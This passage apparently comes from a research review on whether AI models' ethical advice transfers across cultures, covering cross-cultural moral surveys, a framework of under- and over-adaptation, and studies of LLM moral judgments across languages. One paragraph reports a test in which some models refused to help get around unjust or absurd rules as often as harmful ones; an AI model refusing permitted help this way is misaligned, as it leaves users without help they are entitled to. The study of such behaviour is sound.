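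Judgments of blame differ more sharply. In *Small-scale societies exhibit fundamental variation in the role of intentions*, Barrett, Bolyanatz and colleagues (2016) interviewed 322 people in ten societies. Eight were small communities of hunters, herders or farmers, and the other two were in Los Angeles and rural Ukraine. Each person heard four short stories drawn from hitting someone, poisoning a well, stealing a bag and breaking a food taboo. The stories differed in whether the wrongdoer acted on purpose or by accident, or had a motive. Across the ten societies combined, intent made the odds of a judgment one step harsher on a five-point scale five times as high. Its effect was largest in the two Western samples, while on Yasawa in Fiji and among the Himba of Namibia it had no significant overall effect.

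This difference may be less fundamental than it looks to the many people in Europe and America who would regard punishing an accident like a crime as unjust. Even on Yasawa, people excused someone who struck another in self-defence, or to reach a bucket and put out a fire. An apparent disregard for intention can also have another explanation. In *The causal cognition of wrong doing*, Astuti and Bloch (2015) studied incest in Madagascar, where people expect disaster to follow even if the couple did not know they were related, and where the whole community must repair the damage. People there understood that an unwitting couple was less to blame, but they were also thinking about what would become of society if such unions took place. With about 30 people from each society, Barrett's study cannot rule out similar explanations for Yasawa or the Himba.

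The interviews also give evidence of what ordinary people think about relativism. In one story, a man hits a weak person because he sincerely believes that this toughens people up, though his community disagrees. No society treated his belief as an excuse. *Moral parochialism and contextual contingency across seven societies*, by contrast, found that people condemned a wrong less severely when it happened far away or long ago, or when local authorities approved of it. So people give little weight to one person's unusual convictions and more to a community's approval. This pattern does not support either universalism or relativism outright.

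The most recent of these studies, *Exploring cultural and individual differences in the hierarchy of moral concern*, analysed answers from 6,665 people in 41 cultural groups. Participants sorted 30 people, animals and things into four rings according to how much moral concern they thought each deserved. Earlier work in English-speaking countries had found a typical order, with family and friends first, then members of one's own group, outsiders, the environment and criminals. On average across the 41 groups, 11 of the 13 rankings in that order held.

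The groups differed most over animals and nature. *Does a forest matter more than a foreigner?* (Dolan, 2026) reports that only 21 of the 41 groups placed foreign citizens and political opponents above coral reefs and old-growth forests. The participants were university students, with an average age of about 22 according to *High economic inequality is linked to greater moralization*, which appears to use the same data. That paper's list of groups also illustrates Moody-Adams's worry, because it counts England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland separately but treats Nigeria, which has hundreds of ethnic groups, as one group.

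Countries differ most in surveys about particular practices. Christian Today's *In many countries, people see others as morally good* reports a Pew Research Center survey of 25 countries in which the share of adults who called homosexuality wrong ranged from 5% in Germany and Sweden to 96% in Nigeria. At least half the adults in every country surveyed called extramarital affairs wrong.

### Differences within countries

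In Pew's survey, 96% of Nigerians considered homosexuality morally unacceptable, compared with 56% of South Koreans. Guessing that a particular South Korean respondent held this view would therefore be little better than chance.

Differences within countries are often much larger than those between them. *Cross-national insights into moral expansiveness* (2025) used student surveys and nationally representative samples totalling 640,178 people in 86 countries or other groups. At least a quarter of participants valued nature over humans, and about 35% valued humans over nature. National characteristics explained only 5% to 7% of the variation in how much moral worth people assigned, and the rest includes both individual differences and noise in the answers. The Moral Machine data also suggest that common demographic categories explain little of the difference between individuals. Among the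 492,921 visitors who described themselves, no preference out of the nine was reversed by age, education, gender, income, politics or religion.

The best evidence on the diagnosis case comes from *Ethnicity and Attitudes Toward Patient Autonomy* (Blackhall, Murphy and colleagues, 1995), which surveyed 800 people aged 65 and over at 31 senior centres in Los Angeles County, 200 from each of four ethnic groups. One question was whether a doctor should tell a patient that they have cancer that has spread.

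| Group | Thought the patient should be told |
|---|---|
| African American | 88% |
| European American | 87% |
| Mexican American | 65% |
| Korean American | 47% |

The 40-point gap between European and Korean Americans is large, and both groups lived under the same state law. The Los Angeles Times (1995) reported that the researchers attributed the differences mainly to cultural and religious beliefs, and not simply to education, income or years spent in the United States. But on these figures, ethnic group accounts for only about 14% of the variation in answers. Korean Americans were almost evenly divided, so a doctor who assumed that a Korean American patient would want the family to handle the news would often be wrong. The researchers concluded that doctors should ask patients whether they want to receive the information and make the decisions themselves.

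Together, the studies support a moderate version of the argument's first step. Societies approve of many of the same things but differ in how they rank them, how much intention matters to blame, and which practices they condemn. This is close to what Wong's theory predicts, but it also fits a form of universalism in which the best ranking can depend on circumstances. Opinion surveys cannot show which view is correct.

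### What each side expects of an AI adviser

A relativist would say that an AI advising people everywhere must work out whose standards apply before it answers, because no single set of verdicts could be correct for all its users. A model that gave everyone the same verdicts would impose some society's standards on the rest, as Delphi did when it judged Indian table manners by the opinions of American crowdworkers.

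Relativists disagree about whose standards determine whether a moral judgment is true. Appraiser relativists think it's the standards of the person making the judgment, while agent relativists think it's those of the person being judged. Suppose a woman in Chicago asks a chatbot whether her cousin in Seoul was wrong to hide a diagnosis from their grandfather. For agent relativists, the answer depends on the cousin's standards. For appraiser relativists, it depends on the woman's if she is the one judging, but if the chatbot is, it's hard to say which society it belongs to. Both kinds of relativist also have to choose between the standards of a person's nation, religion and family where these conflict.

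A universalist expects the same basic standards to apply to every user. If slavery is wrong everywhere, the model's answers should reflect that, even when the user's neighbours all approve of it. Its practical advice can still vary with local laws, promises and consequences. However, developers may mistake the standards of their own culture for universal ones. Agreement across many societies offers some protection against this mistake, but many societies once accepted slavery.

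Both sides therefore expect some answers to change from country to country. They disagree when only the local morality differs. Suppose two patients in different countries have clearly asked for the truth, under identical laws and hospital rules, but people in one country believe that relatives should decide whether a patient is told. A relativist can accept that one doctor should tell the patient and the other should not. A universalist who thinks that patients everywhere are entitled to the truth expects the model to give both doctors the same answer. Wong's answer would depend on whether a patient can still have a good life under a morality that lets relatives overrule them.

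## What it means for ethical guidance to transfer

Ethical guidance transfers if its answers change when, and only when, the governing norm changes. The governing norm is the rule or standard that properly applies to a question in a given setting. Relativists and universalists disagree about which answers should change from one country to another, but both can use this definition. Even if they identify the governing norm differently, each can check whether a chatbot's answers follow it.

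The norm has to be specific enough to settle the question. "Treat workers fairly" applies in Belfast and Lyon, but it does not settle whether a personnel manager should record workers' religion. The norm counts as changed only if it calls for a different answer. In the diagnosis case, a law that merely let doctors speak to relatives first did not call for one.

Under-adaptation means giving the same answer even though the governing norm has changed. A chatbot makes this error if it tells the manager in Lyon to record religion because that is right in Belfast. Over-adaptation means changing the answer even though the norm has not changed. Suppose a patient in Los Angeles asks for their diagnosis. A chatbot over-adapts if it advises the doctor to stay silent because the patient is Korean American, since the norm is the same as for any other patient who asks.

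| | The answer stays the same | The answer changes |
|---|---|---|
| **The governing norm is the same** | Transfer | Over-adaptation |
| **The governing norm has changed** | Under-adaptation | Transfer, if the new answer is right |

The table assumes that the original answer was sound. The condition in the last cell matters because a model that learns a hospital is in France could drop its British advice and then invent a French rule. ContextAdapt calls the target "calibrated contextual adaptation".

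### Why an average score can hide the failure

Suppose a test has 100 yes-or-no questions. In settings A and B, 80 of them have the same right answer and 20 have opposite answers. In A, a tool answers 95% of each group correctly, which is 76 of the 80 and 19 of the 20. It gives the same answers in B. The 76 are still right, but the 19 are wrong, and the one it missed among the 20 is now right by luck. The tool scores 77% in B overall and only 5% on the 20 questions that differ.

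If *a* is the tool's accuracy in A and *d* is the share of questions whose answers differ, a tool that never adapts has this accuracy in B:

a(1 − d) + (1 − a)d

If the countries differed on only five of the hundred questions, the same tool would score 90.5%. A high score in a new country may therefore mean only that the test contains few questions on which the countries differ.

Counting how many answers change does not solve the problem either. The table compares three tools that are equally accurate in A. One acts at random, so its results are averages.

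| What the tool does in B | Under-adaptation | Over-adaptation | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats its answers from A | 20 of 20 | 0 of 80 | 77% |
| Reverses 20 answers at random | 16 of 20 | 16 of 80 | 66% |
| Reverses the 20 that should change | 0 of 20 | 0 of 80 | 95% |

The random tool changes the right number of answers but does worse than the tool that never adapts. Researchers need to report both error rates, so they must first decide whether the governing norm differs for each question.

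### Verdicts, reasons and methods

A tool may offer a verdict, reasons for it or a method for reaching one, and each can transfer without the others.

Suppose a patient asks for their diagnosis, and a chatbot advises the doctor to share it "because the law gives patients a right to it". In a country without such a law, the recommendation is still right but the reason is false. The doctor may then cite a non-existent law to the family, or rely on it in the next case.

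The reasons behind ethical guidance can also transfer when the verdict does not. For example, respect for patients' wishes is a reason to tell one patient their diagnosis and to withhold it from another who does not want to know.

A method might be to ask the patient how much they want to hear, check the law and the hospital's policy, and then decide. Methods often transfer best because the user has to gather local facts that would only be assumed in a ready-made verdict. But methods also depend on local conditions. A doctor can't follow the advice "Refer it to the ethics committee" in a clinic that has no committee, and may find it hard to question a patient alone where relatives attend every consultation. A method also leaves more work to a user who may have wanted an answer.

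In a survey of 69 papers, Snoswell and colleagues found that researchers tested models' verdicts in all but one and asked for justifications in 33. The chatbot that cited the non-existent law would get full marks on a test of verdicts alone.

### Matching local opinion and being right

The norm that properly applies in a place may differ from what most people there believe. For conventions, the two are nearly the same. If mourners at a Hindu funeral regard white as respectful, then wearing white is respectful there. The law can differ from what most people believe, since most employers in a town might be wrong about which records they may keep. On moral questions, a universalist thinks a whole society can be mistaken. Even a relativist can distinguish a society's standards from its majority opinion, because people sometimes misapply their own standards.

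In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026) compare ethics with mathematics. A system that perfectly predicted people's answers to maths questions would reproduce their mistakes, such as the belief that division always makes a number smaller. A model that predicted a country's moral opinions would likewise reproduce any mistakes in them.

Tests often obscure this distinction. Of the 69 papers in the same survey, 52 compared models' verdicts with a reference answer, which might come from crowdworkers or experts. As with Delphi, a high score shows only agreement with whoever supplied the reference answer.

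The philosopher Seth Lazar proposes a different standard in *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, which evaluates whether answers are reasonable, meaning that they are well reasoned and fall within a socially acceptable range. With this standard, a tester doesn't have to pick one right answer where thoughtful people disagree. It helps less with transfer, because the acceptable range can vary. Advice to let the family decide might fall within the range in Seoul and outside it in Sydney, so the tester still has to choose whose range to use.

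### How far the comparison with medical trials goes

Researchers in medicine and social science also need to know when a finding from one population applies to another. In the 2010s, the computer scientists Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim developed a formal account of this problem, which they call transportability.

Suppose a trial in Los Angeles finds that a treatment raises the recovery rate by 10 percentage points among younger patients and 30 among older ones. If half the patients there are older, the average effect is 20 points. If three-quarters of New York's patients are older, and the treatment works equally well at each age in both cities, the average effect in New York is 25 points. The general formula for this kind of case is

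P\*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) × P\*(z)

The left side is the chance of outcome *y* (recovery) in the new population if everyone receives treatment *x*. The right side uses the chance of recovery in each age group *z* from the trial, and each group's share of the new population. Repeating the calculation without the treatment and subtracting the result gives the treatment's effect.

To use the theory, researchers draw a diagram of the causes and mark where the two populations may differ. The diagram shows whether they can calculate the answer by combining the trial with observations of the new population, or need further experiments or assumptions.

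Some of this carries over to ethics. It is more useful to ask which features of two settings differ, and whether the ethical answer depends on them, than to ask whether two countries are broadly alike. The formula can also apply directly to factual claims within ethical advice, such as a claim about how much distress a diagnosis causes.

The comparison fails for the norms themselves. Recovery means the same thing in both cities, and a second trial in New York could expose a mistake in the calculation. But the standard for a right answer may differ between two ethical settings, and no trial could show that the doctor applied the wrong one. More data about the new population would not show which standard applies, because surveys and statistics describe what people there do and think. Someone still has to add a premise about what has authority, such as "the patient decides" or "the law settles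 this".

Ethical guidance also has no good equivalent to averaging results. A hospital can plan around an average recovery rate, but if half of patients want to hear bad news and half do not, a doctor cannot average those preferences to decide whether to tell the next patient.

### Three obstacles to testing

In *A Roadmap for Evaluating Moral Competence in Large Language Models* (*Nature*, February 2026), Haas, Bridgers and Manzini, with colleagues at Google DeepMind and several universities, set out three challenges for researchers: the facsimile problem, moral multidimensionality and moral pluralism.

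The facsimile problem is that a model may imitate moral reasoning well without basing its answer on the considerations that matter. Models have learned from the standard dilemmas and the published commentary on them, so they may give impressive answers from memory. The group therefore wants questions that models have not seen before. According to UAB Reporter (2026), a university news site, one of the group's examples involves artificial insemination and a father who becomes his own half-brother. Remembered answers are a particular risk for transfer because they may fit only the commentators' own setting.

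Moral multidimensionality means that many features can affect a moral judgment, depending on the context. Lying to a spouse is usually wrong, but usually not when it is part of planning a surprise party. The day of the week makes no difference. Haas's group recommends varying both relevant and irrelevant features in each question. A test of transfer needs both, because only changes to relevant features can reveal under-adaptation and only changes to irrelevant ones can reveal over-adaptation.

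Moral pluralism is the variation in moral standards between cultures and areas of life. The group suggests that a global initiative may have to develop separate tests for different cultures. Whoever writes those tests will have to decide whether the answers marked correct should reflect only local opinion or something more.

### Changes that should make no difference

A morally irrelevant label on an option can determine a model's choice. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) presented 50,000 self-driving car dilemmas based on the Moral Machine experiment to LLaMa2-7B-chat, a small model from Meta, first with the options labelled "Case 1" and "Case 2" and then with "(A)" and "(B)". With the new labels, the model almost always chose (B) or gave no valid answer, and its measured preferences almost entirely reversed.

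That model dates from 2023, so the size of the effect is weak evidence about current models. But Oh and Demberg found that small changes to the prompt could disturb the preferences of every model they tested, though the models remained accurate on questions that posed no dilemma. A researcher who used different labels in two languages could therefore mistake the effect of the labels for a cultural difference.

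Irrelevant stories can also influence models. Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, added short emotional passages, such as descriptions of a foul smell or a pleasant picnic, to moral questions. Unpleasant passages reduced the tendency of Llama-3.2-3B, another small model, to follow moral rules by more than 30% on average, even where one option was clearly better. GPT-4.1, the only large commercial model of the four tested, showed no significant shift on two of the three sets of questions.

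### Changes that may matter

A tool that ignored the setting entirely would pass all the tests above. Transfer requires both what Lazar calls robustness, which is steadiness under irrelevant changes, and what Lazar calls coherence, which means that judgments make sense together when the cases differ in relevant ways.

Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, tested 22 models on moral dilemmas, varying features known to shift people's moral judgments. They began with 302 dilemmas in which one option breaks a moral rule, such as "Do not kill", and wrote up to three variants of each. One variant spelled out the benefits of breaking the rule, another vividly described the suffering it would relieve, and another replaced a stranger with someone close, such as a relative.

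Their measure, the contextual preference shift, is a simple subtraction:

shift = P(breaks the rule | variant) − P(breaks the rule | original)

If a model breaks the rule in 20% of its answers to the original and 32% of its answers to the variant, the shift is 0.12, or 12 percentage points. To keep labels and wording from distorting the result, the researchers asked each question 60 times, ten for each combination of three question formats and two option orders.

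Nearly all the models shifted towards breaking the rule, most by an average of 5 to 15 points. A shift of that size reverses a model's usual choice only if it was already close to evenly divided. Models that strongly favoured following the rules in the original dilemmas shifted about as much as the others.

The measure shows how much a model responds to a change, but not whether it should respond. Some people think that a parent may smuggle an illegal medicine for their own child but not for a stranger, while others think the relationship makes no difference. A shift of 12 points could therefore be good adaptation or over-adaptation, depending on which view is right. Averaging the shifts can also hide large changes, because a rise on one dilemma can cancel out a fall on another.

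Sauter and Schirmer also surveyed 132 people on 20 of the dilemmas. A close relationship shifted people's responses most, by about 12 points, and an explicit statement of the benefits shifted them least, by about 8. For most of the models, the statement of the benefits had the largest effect.

Agreement with people on the original dilemmas did not predict agreement about how context matters. OpenHermes-2.5-Mistral-7B, a small open model, agreed with the survey on only 35% of the originals, but its shifts in response to suffering correlated with people's at 0.61. Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed on 50% of the originals, but its shifts correlated with people's at only 0.20. Correlations based on 20 dilemmas are imprecise, so the ranking of individual models could easily change. Still, the result does not support the common practice of testing a model on one version of each case and assuming it will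 adapt as people do.

The researchers raised and lowered one small model's sensitivity using activation steering, which adds a fixed pattern to the model's internal activity as it answers. They suggest that a legal tool might need less sensitivity than a personal assistant. But lowering sensitivity in general would make under-adaptation more likely as it reduced over-adaptation, because the adjustment does not distinguish the cases where context should matter.

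A test that Lazar describes comes closer to the definition of transfer, because it specifies when the answer should change. Lazar's team asked models to help get around rules. Some rules were unjust, absurd or imposed by someone without authority, and the team regarded helping as harmless in these cases. In others, the model would have been right to refuse. OpenAI's GPT models refused at nearly the same high rate in all conditions, and xAI's Grok was willing to help with many requests of both kinds. Claude and Gemini were better at telling the two kinds apart. The scores depend on the team's judgment of which rules deserve obedience, which people in another country might dispute.

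Unfamiliar settings may be especially difficult for models. In another of the team's tests, models compared statements that differed in the amount of something good or bad. Their preferences should have risen steadily as a good thing increased and fallen steadily as a bad thing did. The best models scored between 70% and 80%. Models tended to be less coherent on subjects further from their alignment training. If the same is true of cultures and legal systems, models will be less dependable in those their developers gave less thought to.

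### Noticing what matters and what is missing

Most of these tests state the relevant facts plainly. The *Discerning What Matters* study, first released in 2025, tested whether six models from 2024 and early 2025 could find such facts themselves.

In the study's first experiment, models and members of the public analysed 12 published dilemmas, and 590 people compared the answers in pairs. They rated four of the six models above the public at picking out the morally relevant features, and four at identifying what further information would help. No model did significantly worse than the public on any of the five skills examined.

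The second experiment used 12 new cases with the relevant facts buried among irrelevant details. Three of the models now did significantly worse than the public at picking out what mattered. The estimates imply that raters would prefer Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answer to the human one only about 41% of the time. Professional philosophers did no better than the public. The researchers set the models a fairly high standard by choosing the best of several human answers to each case. Twelve cases are also too few to support firm conclusions about any one model.

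A follow-up, *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (Kilov, Yanik Guyot and colleagues, 2026), suggests that newer models handle irrelevant detail much better. Eight recent models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, listed the relevant features of 1,000 short cases, then did so again after the researchers added emotional stories, irrelevant details or unrelated chat histories. A program then scored how close the two lists were in meaning. Lists for the same case averaged between 0.80 and 0.86, depending on the model, while lists for unrelated cases averaged between 0.57 and 0.69. The additions often changed how many features a model listed but had little effect on the content.

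This is good evidence that current models can ignore irrelevant details in short English texts, but not that they would notice a relevant difference between two countries. As the researchers acknowledge, a model that gave generic answers would score perfectly on their measure. The earlier study also deliberately excluded legal and institutional questions, on which settings often differ most.

When ethical guidance is applied in a new setting, the right answer may depend on a fact nobody has mentioned, such as the country, and the best response may be to ask. In the second experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash was the only model that identified missing information better than the public did. Snoswell and colleagues found that only three of the 69 papers in their survey tested this ability, probably because most tests allow a model only one reply to a fixed scenario, so it cannot ask questions.

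## How models' moral judgments hold up across cultures and languages

To adapt its moral advice to a country, a model needs information about what people there think and must use it when a user asks for help. Researchers usually test whether a model has this information by having it predict survey answers. To test whether the model uses it, many ask the same question in several languages and check whether the answers move towards local opinion.

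These tests are relevant to transfer because a model that misjudges local opinion is likely to misjudge what a custom expresses, or what a patient whose wishes are unknown would probably want. They don't measure transfer directly, because the norm that applies can differ from what most people believe.

### Whether models know what people in different countries think

Zewail, Figueroa and colleagues (2026), in *Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models*, asked OpenAI's GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o how the average person in each of 48 countries would fill in the moral foundations questionnaire. They compared the predictions with the answers of 90,802 people from those countries. Overall, the models overestimated how much people care about suffering and underestimated how much they care about purity. The newest of the three models dates from 2024.

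The errors also differed by region. According to *Scientists tested AI's moral compass* (Dolan, 2026), the models overestimated how much people in Western countries such as the United States, Canada and Australia say they care about morality, and underestimated it in countries such as Nigeria, Morocco and Indonesia.

The researchers calculated a model's total error for each country by squaring its errors on the six foundations, adding them up and taking the square root. If a model is 0.5 points too low on purity, 0.3 too low on equality and right about the other four, its total error is √(0.25 + 0.09), or about 0.58. Total error was largest in the Middle East and sub-Saharan Africa.

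The team also tested whether using English explained the result. They surveyed another 4,666 people in nine non-English-speaking countries, using local languages such as Arabic, Spanish and Urdu, and questioned the models in the same languages. The models still underestimated the moral concern of non-Western populations. The pattern also appeared in data from 63 countries collected with a different questionnaire, which covers seven forms of cooperation, such as family loyalty and bravery.

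One weakness is that people in some countries tend to agree with survey statements more readily than people in others, whatever the statements say. This tendency would raise all of a country's scores and make an accurate prediction look too low. A second questionnaire that also asks for ratings would not remove the problem. The main sample was also collected online, so it may over-represent people who are educated and well connected.

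Models do better when they judge particular acts. *EvalMORAAL* (Mohammadi, Giachanou and Bagheri, 2025) tested 20 models from 2020 to 2025. For each country and topic, such as divorce in Egypt, a model recalled the main social norms, reasoned about whether the act was acceptable in that culture, and then gave a score from −1 to 1. The paper compared these scores with survey answers on 19 acts in 55 countries from the World Values Survey, and on eight topics in 39 countries from a 2013 Pew survey. Claude 3 Opus had the highest correlation with the World Values Survey, at 0.90, and GPT-4o's was 0.89. Across all the models, the correlation averaged 0.82 for Western regions but 0.61 for the rest.

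GPT-4o therefore did well here and poorly in the study by Zewail and colleagues. Part of the explanation may be that a correlation across many acts can be high even if the model knows nothing about the differences between countries. Suppose a model gives the same two scores for every country:

| Act and country | Survey average | Model's score |
|---|---|---|
| Divorce in country A | 0.60 | 0.30 |
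| Stealing in country A | −0.80 | −0.85 |
| Divorce in country B | 0.00 | 0.30 |
| Stealing in country B | −0.90 | −0.85 |

The correlation between the two columns is 0.94 because the model correctly predicts that people everywhere think worse of stealing than of divorce. It fails to predict the one large difference between the countries, which is that people in A accept divorce much more readily. A fixed ranking of acts based mostly on Western opinion would also fit Western countries better, so it could produce a regional gap like the one Mohammadi and colleagues found. To show that a model can predict how countries differ, researchers would have to take one act at a time and check whether the model ranks the countries correctly.

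Even the best group of models missed the survey average on political violence by an average of 0.41, or about 1.8 points on the survey's ten-point scale. Their average error on cheating on taxes was 0.18, or 0.8 points. An adviser with an error of nearly two points on political violence could mistake a small minority's view for a respectable local position.

#### Results from newer models

Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, tested four more recent models on 101 World Values Survey questions across 13 combinations of language and country, including Arabic in Egypt, Jordan and Morocco, and English in Britain, Kenya and the United States. For each question, they first recorded the model's answer to an English prompt that mentioned no country. They then changed the prompt and measured how much closer the new answer was to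 the answers of people in the country. When they changed only the language, they compared the model's answers with those of people interviewed in that language.

The table shows the average reduction in the gap between the model's answer and people's answers, on a scale from 0 to 1. A negative number means the gap grew.

| Model | Local language only | Local language, and told the user's country | Local language, and asked to predict a local person's answer |
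|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.005 | 0.007 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.010 | 0.018 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.012 | 0.038 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.034 | −0.007 | 0.034 |

When the researchers asked the four models to predict how people in a country would answer, all four moved closer to the human answers, so they have some information about how countries differ. The gap between GPT-5.4's answers and the human answers fell by about a fifth, from 0.343 to 0.270. The remaining gap overstates the model's error, because the researchers compared a single answer with the whole spread of human answers. If 62% of people in a country say yes and 38% say no, the best possible single answer still leaves a gap of 0.38.

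The models improved most on religion, gender roles and attitudes to work, and least on trust in institutions and on democracy. A model needs only a rough stereotype to improve on the first three topics, such as the idea that Jordanians are more religious than the people whose views it gives by default. Stereotypes help less with trust in the courts or the police, where an outsider would need to know more about the country. Jordan, Egypt, India and China were among the countries with the largest gains.

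### Whether changing the language brings in local morality

Many people never tell a chatbot where they live, but they do write in their own language. The first column of the table suggests that a question in Hindi, for example, is not enough to bring out Hindi speakers' morality, which a model may not have learned along with the language. Changing only the language moved the four models' answers by between 0.11 and 0.14 on average, but mostly not closer to what speakers of that language think.

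The same problem appears with moral dilemmas. *One Model, Many Morals* (Farid, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 open-weight models, which anyone can download, in six languages. A later version includes models from 2026. One of the study's four question sets, UniMoral, comes with judgments that native speakers made separately in each language. The researchers used F1 to score each model's agreement with the majority of native speakers. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a model misses correct answers or gives wrong ones.

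| Language | Agreement with native speakers (F1) |
|---|---|
| English | 0.75 |
| Spanish | 0.63 |
| Chinese | 0.62 |
| Russian | 0.57 |
| Arabic | 0.47 |
| Hindi | 0.32 |

Translation cannot explain this pattern, because the judgments were originally made in each language. The models also did not do best in the language of the people who supplied the right answers. On Chinese questions with Chinese judgments, they scored highest in Russian, at 0.51, and slightly higher in English than in Chinese.

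A model can score low for reasons other than applying foreign morals. On a test with two equally common answers, a model that gave the same answer every time would score 0.33. The Hindi result is about that low, so some of the models may have struggled to do the task in Hindi. One model's explanations were also shorter in Hindi. In some languages, native speakers may have disagreed more with each other, which would make the majority view harder to predict.

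The models' reasoning differed much less across languages than their verdicts did. Farid and colleagues had another model label the ethical theories in the explanations given by Qwen3.5-27B, the model with the best average score. Utilitarian reasoning, which judges acts by their consequences for everyone's welfare, was the most common in five of the six languages. In Hindi, the most common was deontology, which judges acts by duties and rules. The researchers note that this fits earlier work on the importance of duty in South Asia, but Chinese, Arabic and Russian showed no comparable local emphasis.

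This evidence is weaker than the scores because it concerns one model, and a human expert checked the labelling of only 40 explanations. A written explanation may also reflect little of how a model reached its verdict. Still, the researchers found a similar mismatch when they compared the verdicts with native speakers' moral foundations scores. How much people valued care did not predict the models' choices in any of the six languages, and for Arabic, Chinese and Hindi none of the foundations did.

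#### The morals of stories

Most of these tests offer a fixed set of answers. Wu and Piper (2026), in *Lessons Without Borders?*, instead asked people and models what a story teaches. One reader of Aesop's fable about the ant who refuses to feed the grasshopper might conclude that hard work pays off, and another that those who have food should share it.

The researchers took plot summaries of 14 novels, one from each of 14 countries, and translated each into all 14 countries' languages. For each story in each language, three people each wrote a moral, which gave 588 human answers. The researchers gave models the same summaries and told them to answer as a native speaker from the country. A program then scored how similar the morals were in meaning.

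The morals that GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash drew from stories were closer to a typical person's than two people's morals were to each other. But the models' morals varied much less between languages than people's did. GPT-4o's moral for one story included the word "justice" in 12 of the 14 languages. Both models favoured widely shared values such as security and benevolence, and mentioned power and pleasure less often than people did.

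Wu and Piper interpret this as cultural flattening. However, people who wrote in the same language agreed only slightly more than people who wrote in different ones. The similarity score was 0.42 between languages and about 0.01 higher within them, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Nearly all the human variety therefore came from differences between individuals. Fourteen people will write more varied morals than one model answering 14 times, even if culture influenced none of them. The study shows that the models' answers vary less than those of a group of people, but not how much of that difference is due to culture.

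In more than 2,100 comparisons, people from the same language groups preferred GPT-4o's morals to human ones, including those written by people from their own culture. Among human morals, they slightly preferred those from their own culture. A company that relied on user ratings could therefore conclude that its model suits every market, although it gives nearly the same lesson in all of them.

#### Distances between countries

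If a model gives similar answers in different languages, its answers will make countries look more alike than they are. Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli measured this in *Multilingual Large Language Models and cultural diversity* (2026), using GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. They asked the model how justifiable 13 acts are, using the exact wording of the World Values Survey and its European counterpart in each country's survey languages. For countries with several survey languages, they weighted the answers by the number of interviews in each language.

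They then calculated how far apart each pair of countries was in people's answers and in the model's. Western countries were closer to much of the rest of the world in the model's answers than in people's. Distances within the Western group and within the non-Western group were mostly the same or slightly larger.

The effect depended on the topic. On homosexuality, abortion, divorce, euthanasia and casual sex, the model's answers clustered in the range typical of Western countries, whatever the language. The paper gives conflicting accounts of whether this made the model stricter or more permissive than people elsewhere. But on political violence, the model's answers varied more between countries than people's did.

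The study also shows why language is a poor stand-in for culture. Interviewers in Egypt, Iraq, Jordan, Libya, Morocco and Tunisia all used Arabic, so the model's answers are the same for all six countries. Interviewers used English for every interview in Britain and 86% of those in Kenya. However well a model learned the values of each language's speakers, language alone would not distinguish a Kenyan from a Briton, or a Tunisian from an Iraqi. Language is also a poor guide to law, since countries that share a language often have different legal systems.

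### Whether language carries experience of weak institutions

GPT-4o-mini condemned bribery, tax cheating, fare-dodging and false benefit claims almost equally in every language, and more harshly than people in most countries do. Advice this uniform could be mistaken, because whether the family with the food stall is justified in paying the corrupt clerk depends on how well the local institutions work.

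People who live with corrupt officials may write about bribes differently from people who don't, and a model might learn the difference from their languages. Powdthavee (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?*, tested this in two studies, each using six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o and DeepSeek V3, and nine languages from Danish to Bengali. Denmark scores 89 out of 100 on an index of how free of corruption people believe the public sector to be, and Powdthavee gave Bengali a score of 23.

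In Study 1, the models used a five-point scale to rate how acceptable various acts were. Some scenarios named an institution, for example by asking about an informal payment to an official for a permit. The controls concerned private matters, such as deceiving a friend. If a language reflects its speakers' experience of institutions, ratings should differ more between languages in the institutional scenarios than in the controls.

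Ratings varied about as much between languages for the institutional scenarios (a typical spread of 0.19 points) as for the controls (0.20). Language accounted for less than 0.2% of the variation in ratings. Ratings did not differ significantly more between languages from places with very different institutions than between other pairs of languages.

Powdthavee suspected that models learn in training to respond uniformly to words such as "bribe" or "evasion", which would hide any differences between languages. Study 2 therefore added an ambiguous version of each institutional scenario, which described the situation without naming the failure. Before collecting the data, Powdthavee registered the main prediction, that responses would differ more between languages in the ambiguous version than in the explicit one.

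The table gives the main results. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as strong as the one observed if there were no real effect. Researchers usually call a result significant if its p-value is below .05.

| Comparison in Study 2 | p-value |
|---|---|
| Ambiguous against explicit (the main prediction) | .086 |
| Ambiguous against controls (secondary) | .007 |
| Explicit against controls (secondary) | .142 |
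| Link between ratings and institutional quality, ambiguous version, all nine languages | .206 |
| The same link without Chinese | .033 |

The result for the main prediction was not statistically significant. The paper's argument relies heavily on the second and third rows, where the ambiguous scenarios differ significantly from the controls and the explicit ones do not. But this does not show that the ambiguous and explicit scenarios differ from each other. The first row tests that difference directly, and the result is inconclusive.

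Translation could also explain some of the results in the second row. For each language, Powdthavee used one translation of each ambiguous scenario but averaged the ratings from two translations of each explicit and control scenario. Odd wording in a single translation would look like a difference between languages, and averaging across two would partly cancel out its effect.

The last two rows show tests of whether models' ratings differ most between languages whose speakers live under very different institutions. With all nine languages, the correlation was 0.16 and could easily be due to chance. Powdthavee then noticed that Chinese did not fit the pattern, removed it, and got a correlation of 0.52. One reason to treat Chinese separately is that developers of Chinese models restrict what the models say about corruption and government. But Powdthavee decided to remove Chinese after seeing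 the data, and describes the result as a hypothesis for a new study to test.

Another planned test did reach significance (p = .036). The link with institutional quality was stronger in the ambiguous scenarios than in the explicit ones, where the correlation was negative. However, Powdthavee did not apply the registered correction for multiple tests, and the result might not have remained significant with it.

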